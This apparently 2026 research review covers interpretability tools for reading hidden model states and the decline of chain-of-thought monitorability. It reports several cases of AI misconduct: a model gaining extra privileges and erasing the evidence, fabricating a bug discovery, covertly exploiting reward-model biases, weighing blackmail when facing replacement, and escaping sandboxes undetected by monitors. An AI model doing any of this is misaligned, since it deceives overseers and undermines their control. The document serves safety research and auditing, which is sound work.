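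Invented details were common, and reinforcement learning did not reduce them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were related to the topic. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. The team therefore advises reading descriptions for recurring themes and distrusting specifics. Recurrence is helpful but not independent confirmation, since the same verbalizer writes every description and may repeat a mistake.

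*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes adding a reward for details that match the text exactly, and reports more truthful descriptions from an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B. The reward addresses only claims that anyone can already check against the text. The main reason to use an NLA is to learn what the model suspects or intends, and claims about that could stay just as unreliable while the description as a whole looked more trustworthy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring each claim to be true of the hidden state and grounded in it.

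### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use.

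*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* measured how often the model's hidden states showed signs that it suspected a test. The team used the NLA to describe the hidden states at 50 random tokens from each response, and a language model checked each description for such signs. One positive description was enough to flag the whole transcript. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and less than 1% in real conversations.

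If 50 tokens are checked in each transcript and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of innocent transcripts. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary programming work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This result is reassuring, but 50 transcripts are too few to measure a low rate precisely.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate of suspicion measured with the NLA or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model along a direction representing "this is a test" raised the rate in all six evaluations tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate.

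These results show that the NLA responds to information about tests, but they are weaker evidence that the model suspected it was being tested. Realistic rewriting changes the text, so a detector that only recognised the style of a benchmark would respond in the same way. Steering adds a test-related direction to the hidden states, and the NLA may only be describing that addition. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer that a hidden state comes from a benchmark question even if the model did not.

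Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be a baseline that needs much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the model could draw new conclusions from the full conversation when answering, and might not answer honestly. Both are good reasons to want another method, but the team didn't measure how much better the NLA does than this baseline.

In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA also flagged suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it in writing, mainly because the 50 tokens described seldom came from the relevant sentences. Describing every token is rarely practical, because a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require 5 million tokens of output at 500 tokens per description.

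### Checking a description by other means

In some cases, other methods confirmed what the descriptions suggested. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator that the team had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. This matched an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question and later outweighed a feature for the tool's "92".

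The team also tested descriptions by editing them. If z is the original description and z′ the edited one, the reconstructor gives a steering direction

d = R(z′) − R(z)

and the team changes the model's hidden state to

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

where α sets the size of the push relative to the hidden state. In one experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token produced a direction that made odd answers more common, and it worked better than a random direction. Since the edit named no particular number, it can't have worked just by promoting a word that it contained.

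This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's choice, but it doesn't prove that the original description was accurate. The reconstructor might produce a similar direction from any text in which "penalty" replaces "reward", even one written by someone who hadn't seen the hidden state. Testing such a text would be a simple control. The experiment was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

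Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that used an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The actions are visible in the transcript, so the NLA adds only a motive, which is the hardest part to verify.

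### Finding a hidden objective

In a more demanding test, an auditing agent examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with an implanted flaw. The model's training data included documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. The agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in the scoring.

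Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits such as the chocolate but not the idea behind them. NLAs didn't help when the agent could search the first-stage training documents, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases found.

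However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its parameters already contained information about the invented study. When it received a hidden state about chocolate in a recipe, it might have drawn the study from those parameters, even if the hidden state contained nothing about reward models. The team interprets the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. Drawing out that knowledge may be enough for an audit, but it would not make the description an accurate account of the hidden state.

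Reading a fine-tuned model with an NLA made for the original model avoids this problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the trained model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Because the NLA had never learned the word, it had to get it from the hidden states. The result also suggests that an NLA can remain useful after its target model changes, at least when the change is small.

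### The J-lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produces lists of words instead of sentences (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The J-lens measures which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text.

The team makes use of the fact that a small change to a hidden state in a middle layer also changes the final-layer states at the same position and later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The team averages this matrix over all positions in 1,000 texts:

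J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_middle ]

To read a hidden state h, it multiplies h by J, rescales the result and applies the model's vocabulary matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable words are the reading. In any single text, the effect of a hidden state depends heavily on what the model is writing at the time. Averaging across texts keeps the hidden state's more general tendency to make the model say certain words.

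The logit lens leaves out the multiplication by J, which amounts to assuming that middle and final layers use the same coordinates. Suppose a model's hidden states have two dimensions, and the final layer represents "table" along the first and "spider" along the second. If the later layers swap the two dimensions, a middle-layer state of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3) at the final layer. The logit lens decodes this middle-layer state as "table", while the J-lens includes the swap and decodes it as "spider".

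On six sets of problems with a known but unwritten intermediate concept, the J-lens found the concept more reliably than the logit lens. The advantage was modest on questions that combine two facts and large on several other sets, including arithmetic. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, and neither gives meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the model. Computing J for a new model doesn't require training a second model, and it needs very little data, since ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens.

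### Intermediate results before the answer

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without naming the animal. The J-lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers.

The J-lens can also show several steps in order. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any working. At the last token of the prompt, the J-lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers, which matches the order of the calculation. In another test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The output contained only the copied sentence, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven".

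A reading sometimes appears before the model writes about the same concept. In one case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

A reading could be correct without playing any part in producing the answer. To test this, the team exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Each word has a vector v in the J-lens, and the team measures how strongly a hidden state contains the vectors for two words. It then swaps the two amounts:

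h′ = h + (c_ant − c_spider) · v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant) · v_ant

If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 questions that require an unwritten intermediate fact, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself. This makes it unlikely that the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

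The team also built an ordinary probe direction for each unwritten concept by subtracting average hidden states, and split it into two parts. The part that a few J-lens vectors could express contained only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in only 28%. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little influence on the answer, which may be one reason steering along probe directions often fails.

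When the team swapped one country for another in questions about topics such as capitals and languages, 42 of 48 swaps produced the matching answer, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did at normal strength. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors. Either would be a serious limitation for monitoring mathematical reasoning.

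Removing concepts can also change how a model behaves. In a version of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Removing the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" reduced the share of runs with written suspicion to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. This change is better evidence than the NLA experiments that a model's representation of being tested affects its behavior. Removing an equal number of unrelated vectors would be a useful control, because any disturbance might make the model behave less carefully.

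### Where the readings fail or disagree

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a person has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues built a version with vectors for about 12,700 whole words, which recovers "blackmail" but sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed set of candidate phrases by how well they match a hidden state, then substitutes a different hidden state and checks whether the ranking changes. This is a good test for any such method, since a ranking that stayed the same would reflect the candidates rather than the model's processing.

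A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. The reading might be "subtract", "five" and "eight" whether the model correctly subtracts 5 from 8 or mistakenly subtracts 8 from 5.

If a concept doesn't appear in the reading, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have tracked their length. But numbers appeared in the J-lens only when the team asked for the character count or for something that depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that well-practised operations can bypass the representations that the J-lens reads, and warn that well-practised misconduct might do the same.

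The team examined a model with the same hidden objective as the one in the NLA benchmark and found "reward" and "bias" in the J-lens even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. This supports the NLA's finding, because the J-lens is a fixed matrix and can't recall facts about an invented study. But the team already knew the objective when it chose which two words to count. Used this way, the lens works like a pair of probes and loses the advantage of finding something unexpected.

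The two methods have also given different results. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent either NLA descriptions or J-lens readings and asked it to judge 18 claims about six transcripts from Opus 4.6. The agent did about equally well with both on four transcripts, but much worse with the J-lens on the other two, where it scored 4.5 and 6.0, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the NLA. The comparison favoured the NLA, because the correct answers came from the earlier study that used it.

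One of those two transcripts was the conversation about vodka. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. Either the J-lens missed it or the NLA's descriptions were wrong. The NLA is probably right, since the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne", so it must have been responding to something else in the message. Without that experiment, there would have been little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

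Neither team measured how often its method reveals a wrong reasoning step. The rigged calculator case suggests one way to detect such steps. If the J-lens shows 491 while the written step gives 492, the mismatch could signal an error, much like the pair of probes that Sun, Stolfo and Sachan used for sums. This check would catch errors in writing down a result that the model had computed correctly, but not errors in the computation itself.

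## Models that reason without writing their steps down

The model had not written down any steps when the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn. Ordinary models often solve part of a problem in their layers like this before they write the next word. Researchers have also built models to reason without writing. Some pass hidden vectors forward in place of words, and others run the same layers several times. A detector can read the hidden states of all these models, but there are no written steps to check its readings against.

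### More layers without more words

A transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token. If the model writes nothing down, a calculation in which each step depends on the one before has to fit within those layers, because a result that appears at layer 30 can only affect the layers above it. Writing removes this limit because a written result, such as "21", enters the next position at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can use it. A 40-layer model that answers at once has 40 layers for the calculation, and writing 100 tokens first gives it up to about 4,000 more.

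Continuous thoughts provide extra layers without the words. In an ordinary model, only the chosen token passes from the top of the stack to the bottom of the stack at the next position. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe models without this restriction. At each of K reserved positions, the input is the final-layer hidden state from the position before:

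z_k = h_final(k − 1)

The model then writes its answer in the normal way. Training scores only the visible answer, so a vector z_k need not correspond to a step a person would recognise.

A looped model sends each token through the same block of layers repeatedly. Running two layers eight times gives sixteen layers of computation with the parameters of two. Many designs also feed the original input back in on every pass. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation before writing each token.

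### Which values CODI's vectors contain

Liang and Pan examined CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in continuous thoughts, which are hidden vectors used in place of written steps. The same model learns both as a "teacher" that writes out every step and as a "student" that produces six hidden vectors between a start marker and an end marker before giving the answer. Training rewards correct answers and also pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer toward the teacher's.

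The main model was the tiny transformer from the logit lens example, which has three layers. Its task combines the inputs x_1, x_2 and so on one at a time, keeping the remainder after division by 50:

s_1 = x_1, and s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

Inputs of 3, 4 and 5 again give a middle result of 13 and an answer of 16. The middle result was readable with the lens at all six thoughts. Trained probes detected it more clearly, with confidence approaching 1, and the signal was already present at the start marker after layer 2. The last input, 5 in this example, was readable only at the answer position, where the probe gave it a probability of about 0.85. The model therefore seems to compute 13 early, keep it in the thoughts, and do the final multiplication only when it answers.

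Liang and Pan tested whether the model uses the information the probes found by stopping the answer position from attending to the thoughts and both markers. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing among 50 numbers. They then unblocked one position at a time. In a separate patching test, they gave the model a wrong second input and copied in a single hidden state from a correct run.

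| Position | Middle result readable | Enough by itself when the others are blocked | Answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | yes | no | 100% |
| Thought 1 | yes | mostly | about 80% |
| Thought 2 | yes | mostly | about 70%, in the earlier layers |
| Thoughts 3 and 4 | yes | mostly | 0% |
| Thoughts 5 and 6 | yes | no | 0% |

In the last row, probes can easily read the middle result at thoughts 5 and 6, but neither intervention shows the model using it there. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that the model uses what the probe reads.

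The results for thoughts 3 and 4 seem contradictory, since each can supply the middle result but patching either one has no effect. It would explain this if the model held the same value in several places, because correcting one late copy would leave the earlier ones wrong, and the answer position would still draw on those. Patching the start marker works because the corrected value then passes into every later thought. A failed patch is therefore only weak evidence that a hidden state doesn't matter.

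### Where the steps disappear

On three-step problems, both intermediate results were still readable. On longer problems, tested up to 31 steps, only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably. Lack of room can't fully explain this, because the model has six thoughts and a four-step problem has only three intermediate results.

Liang and Pan attribute the loss to the arithmetic. When the modulus is 50, multiplying often erases information, because 30 of the 50 possible multipliers give the same result for different numbers. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, and has only five possible results. After a few such steps, the early inputs hardly affect the answer, so a model can often succeed by working mainly from the last few inputs. The patching results fit this account, since correcting a later input generally restored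 more answers than correcting an earlier one.

With a prime modulus such as 53, only multiplication by zero gives different numbers the same result, so the answer nearly always depends on every input. The model did worse on these problems, and its intermediate values were hard or impossible to read. The team found the same pattern in a different task, where they could directly set how many steps erased information.

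A missing value can mean that the model skipped the step or that it stored the result in a form the probe could not read. For prime moduli, the drop in accuracy makes it more likely that the model failed to do the calculation. The cause is harder to determine for longer problems with modulus 50, because early inputs still had some effect on the answer. In either case, a readout that performed almost perfectly on two-step problems would miss most of the steps in a ten-step problem.

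### Comparing the vectors with written steps

Chang and colleagues worked with larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, and more natural problems, mainly from GSM8K. They had an equivalent model process a written solution and saved its final-layer state at the end of each step. They then averaged small groups of continuous thoughts, matched each group to a written step by a rule of thumb, and trained a linear map to predict the step's saved state from the group's average.

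The map raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 over using the vectors unchanged. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues applied the model's vocabulary matrix to the averaged thoughts and recovered a token of the matching step with 38% accuracy. They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. A continuous thought and a written step from the same problem share a topic, numbers and difficulty, so a map could predict much of one from the other even if the model never carried out that step. The baseline, which leaves the vectors unchanged, is also easy to beat. A more informative test is whether a thought predicts its own step better than it predicts the other steps of the same solution.

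The interventions give a better idea of how much the model relied on its thoughts. The last column of the table is the change in the natural logarithm of the target answer's probability.

| Change | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought toward a state that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
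| Adjust an early thought to make the right answer likelier | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Insert the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Removing all the thought vectors changed about one in ten answers, and replacing them with those from an unrelated problem changed even fewer. The answers therefore seem to depend more on having ordinary-looking vectors in those positions than on what the vectors contain. By contrast, replacing written reasoning changed nearly every answer.

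The two targeted edits show that the thoughts can affect the answer. But the edit in the fourth row follows the direction that most increases the right answer's probability, and such an edit usually succeeds if the hidden state has any influence on the answer. Its success therefore doesn't show what the thought represented before the edit.

Chang and colleagues interpret the insertion test as successfully transferring "reasoning plans" because 48.3% of the shifts went toward the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If the 48.3% counts how often the other answer became more likely, a change with no particular direction would produce about the same result, since it would make that answer more likely about half the time.

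These results contrast sharply with those for CODI. Liang and Pan's model could barely do its task without access to its continuous thoughts, while the models of Chang and colleagues performed nearly as well without theirs. Liang and Pan's model had three layers and learned only one task, in which the middle result reached the answer through the thoughts. A large pretrained model can probably solve many grade-school problems within its ordinary layers, so monitoring its continuous thoughts could miss the computation that produces the answer.

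### Loops that settle into a cycle

Looped models pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models on 256 grade-school problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state on the 128th pass. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model, but the states in the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

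When the model settles down, each layer in the block reaches its own stable state. These states differ, so the state still changes from layer to layer, in the same sequence on every pass. A detector that measures change between layers would therefore register a lot of it, while one that compares the same layer on successive passes would register almost none.

A simple calculation shows why feeding the input back in can have this effect. Suppose each pass halves a number and adds 3 for the input. Starting from 0, the number becomes 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. Without the halving, it would become 3, 6 and 9 and grow without limit. In three ordinary models converted to looping, the factor corresponding to the one-half here was between 0.45 and 0.52. That factor describes only the linear part of the update, and the calculation does not cover the way Ouro normalises its states.

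This stability makes it easier to build a reference set for detecting errors, since a layer's states look much the same after the first few passes. In Ouro, though, states collected on early passes would be a poor reference for later ones. But settling is unlikely to show whether an answer is right, because most tokens settle. Earlier work on a model with continuous thoughts also found little difference in movement between right and wrong reasoning.

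Blayney and colleagues also found that each pass through a looped model tends to repeat the sequence of operations an ordinary model performs over its full depth, such as gathering information from other tokens and then refining the prediction. They could still apply linear probes and the logit lens at every layer of every pass, although a pass need not correspond to one step of reasoning.

### What leading models can do in their heads

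The amount of work leading models can do without writing it down has risen sharply in 2026. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on AISI's pre-release model tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

AISI measured unwritten reasoning by the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without showing its working. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of human effort, and the model answers much faster.

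Another test gave a similar result. The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long people need for tasks that Astra solves 50% of the time without a chain of thought. The best estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide partly because the test set has few long tasks and Astra solved nearly all of it. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra improved most clearly on tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as following a chain of references.

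AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. A detector that reads only the text may therefore miss a step because the model didn't need to write it down or because it left the step out as instructed.

The obvious alternative is to monitor a model's actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught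 nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Monitors typically review an agent's actions and its reasoning text, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the institute's tests suggest that both are becoming less reliable evidence. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, 凤凰网 reports. Hidden states could provide further evidence, but AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Taylor, commenting personally on an earlier AISI report, says present conditions may be unusually easy. Methods that look inside a model can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have planted and the model can report, but goals that arise in other ways could be harder to find.

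OpenAI's documentation for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

### Better prediction, less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, traces much of the change to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p_1 to p_N, it is

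perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i )

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity (lower is better) is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. This makes sense because much of their training text gives results without the steps that led to them. When an answer comes straight after the question, a model can predict it better only by working it out within its layers. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish figures on it.

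Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning in the OpenAI study, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make models better at controlling what they write. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may still write out steps it could have done without writing, and may never omit something unprompted even if it can do so on request. Wang and colleagues still expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

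Looping may be one of the architectural changes involved. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) recounts press reports from September 2026 that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

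The same article includes a translation of Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Raschka doubts that looping made Astra's written reasoning shorter. He thinks it is shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That is a reasonable explanation for the shorter text, but it doesn't explain why Astra does so much better when it isn't allowed to write any reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, extra depth probably doesn't fully explain that improvement either, and better pretraining could plausibly account for the rest.

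### Checking a readout when there is no text

Experts can mark the first wrong step in written reasoning, as they did for ProcessBench, and researchers can then count how often a detector finds it. Nobody can mark the steps when they are unwritten, so researchers mostly have to rely on interventions and on tasks designed so that the intermediate results are known.

A designed task has one correct answer but may have several correct ways to compute it. To evaluate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model could first add 4 and 17 to get 21. It could also double each number, then add 8 and 34 to get 42, without ever computing 21. In that case, a probe that didn't find 21 would be accurate, but the experiment would count it as a failure. The polynomial task avoids most of this ambiguity because each result feeds into the next, but Liang and Pan's model used a shortcut even there.

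Interventions can test whether a hidden state matters, but a changed answer is weak evidence that the readout identified the state's contents correctly. A stricter test is to predict the new answer in advance, as in the J-lens experiment that replaced a spider with an ant. In the polynomial task, the inputs 2, 4 and 5 give a middle result of 9 and an answer of 46, while the inputs 3, 4 and 5 give an answer of 16. If copying a thought from the first run into the second changes the answer from 16 to 46, the thought must have carried something equivalent to the 9. Liang and Pan made swaps of this kind between prompts with the same last input, and the answers changed mainly when they swapped the start marker or the first two thoughts.

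Even then, the copied thought might contain the inputs 2 and 4 rather than 9, with the multiplication still to be done. Prompts that begin with 4 and 2, or with 1 and 8, also give 9. If thoughts from all three runs were interchangeable and the probe gave the same reading for each, the evidence that the thought stores 9 would be much stronger.

None of these checks shows that a readout can detect errors, which requires it to report the value the model actually computed even when that value is wrong. Researchers could test this by counting how often the model's wrong answers match the ones that the probe's readings predict. For example, if the probe reads 14 where the correct middle result is 13, the final answer should be 21, the remainder when 14 × 5 + 1 is divided by 50. A high match rate would show that the probe follows the model's actual calculation and has not merely learned to work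 out the correct value from the inputs.

Such a test needs arithmetic simple enough for a program to predict the consequence of every error. A 40-minute competition problem has many possible routes and no agreed list of intermediate results, so researchers would have to validate a readout for Astra on small problems and then rely on it for problems where nobody could check it. CODI's results give some reason for caution, since its readable steps began to disappear when the problems grew from three steps to four.
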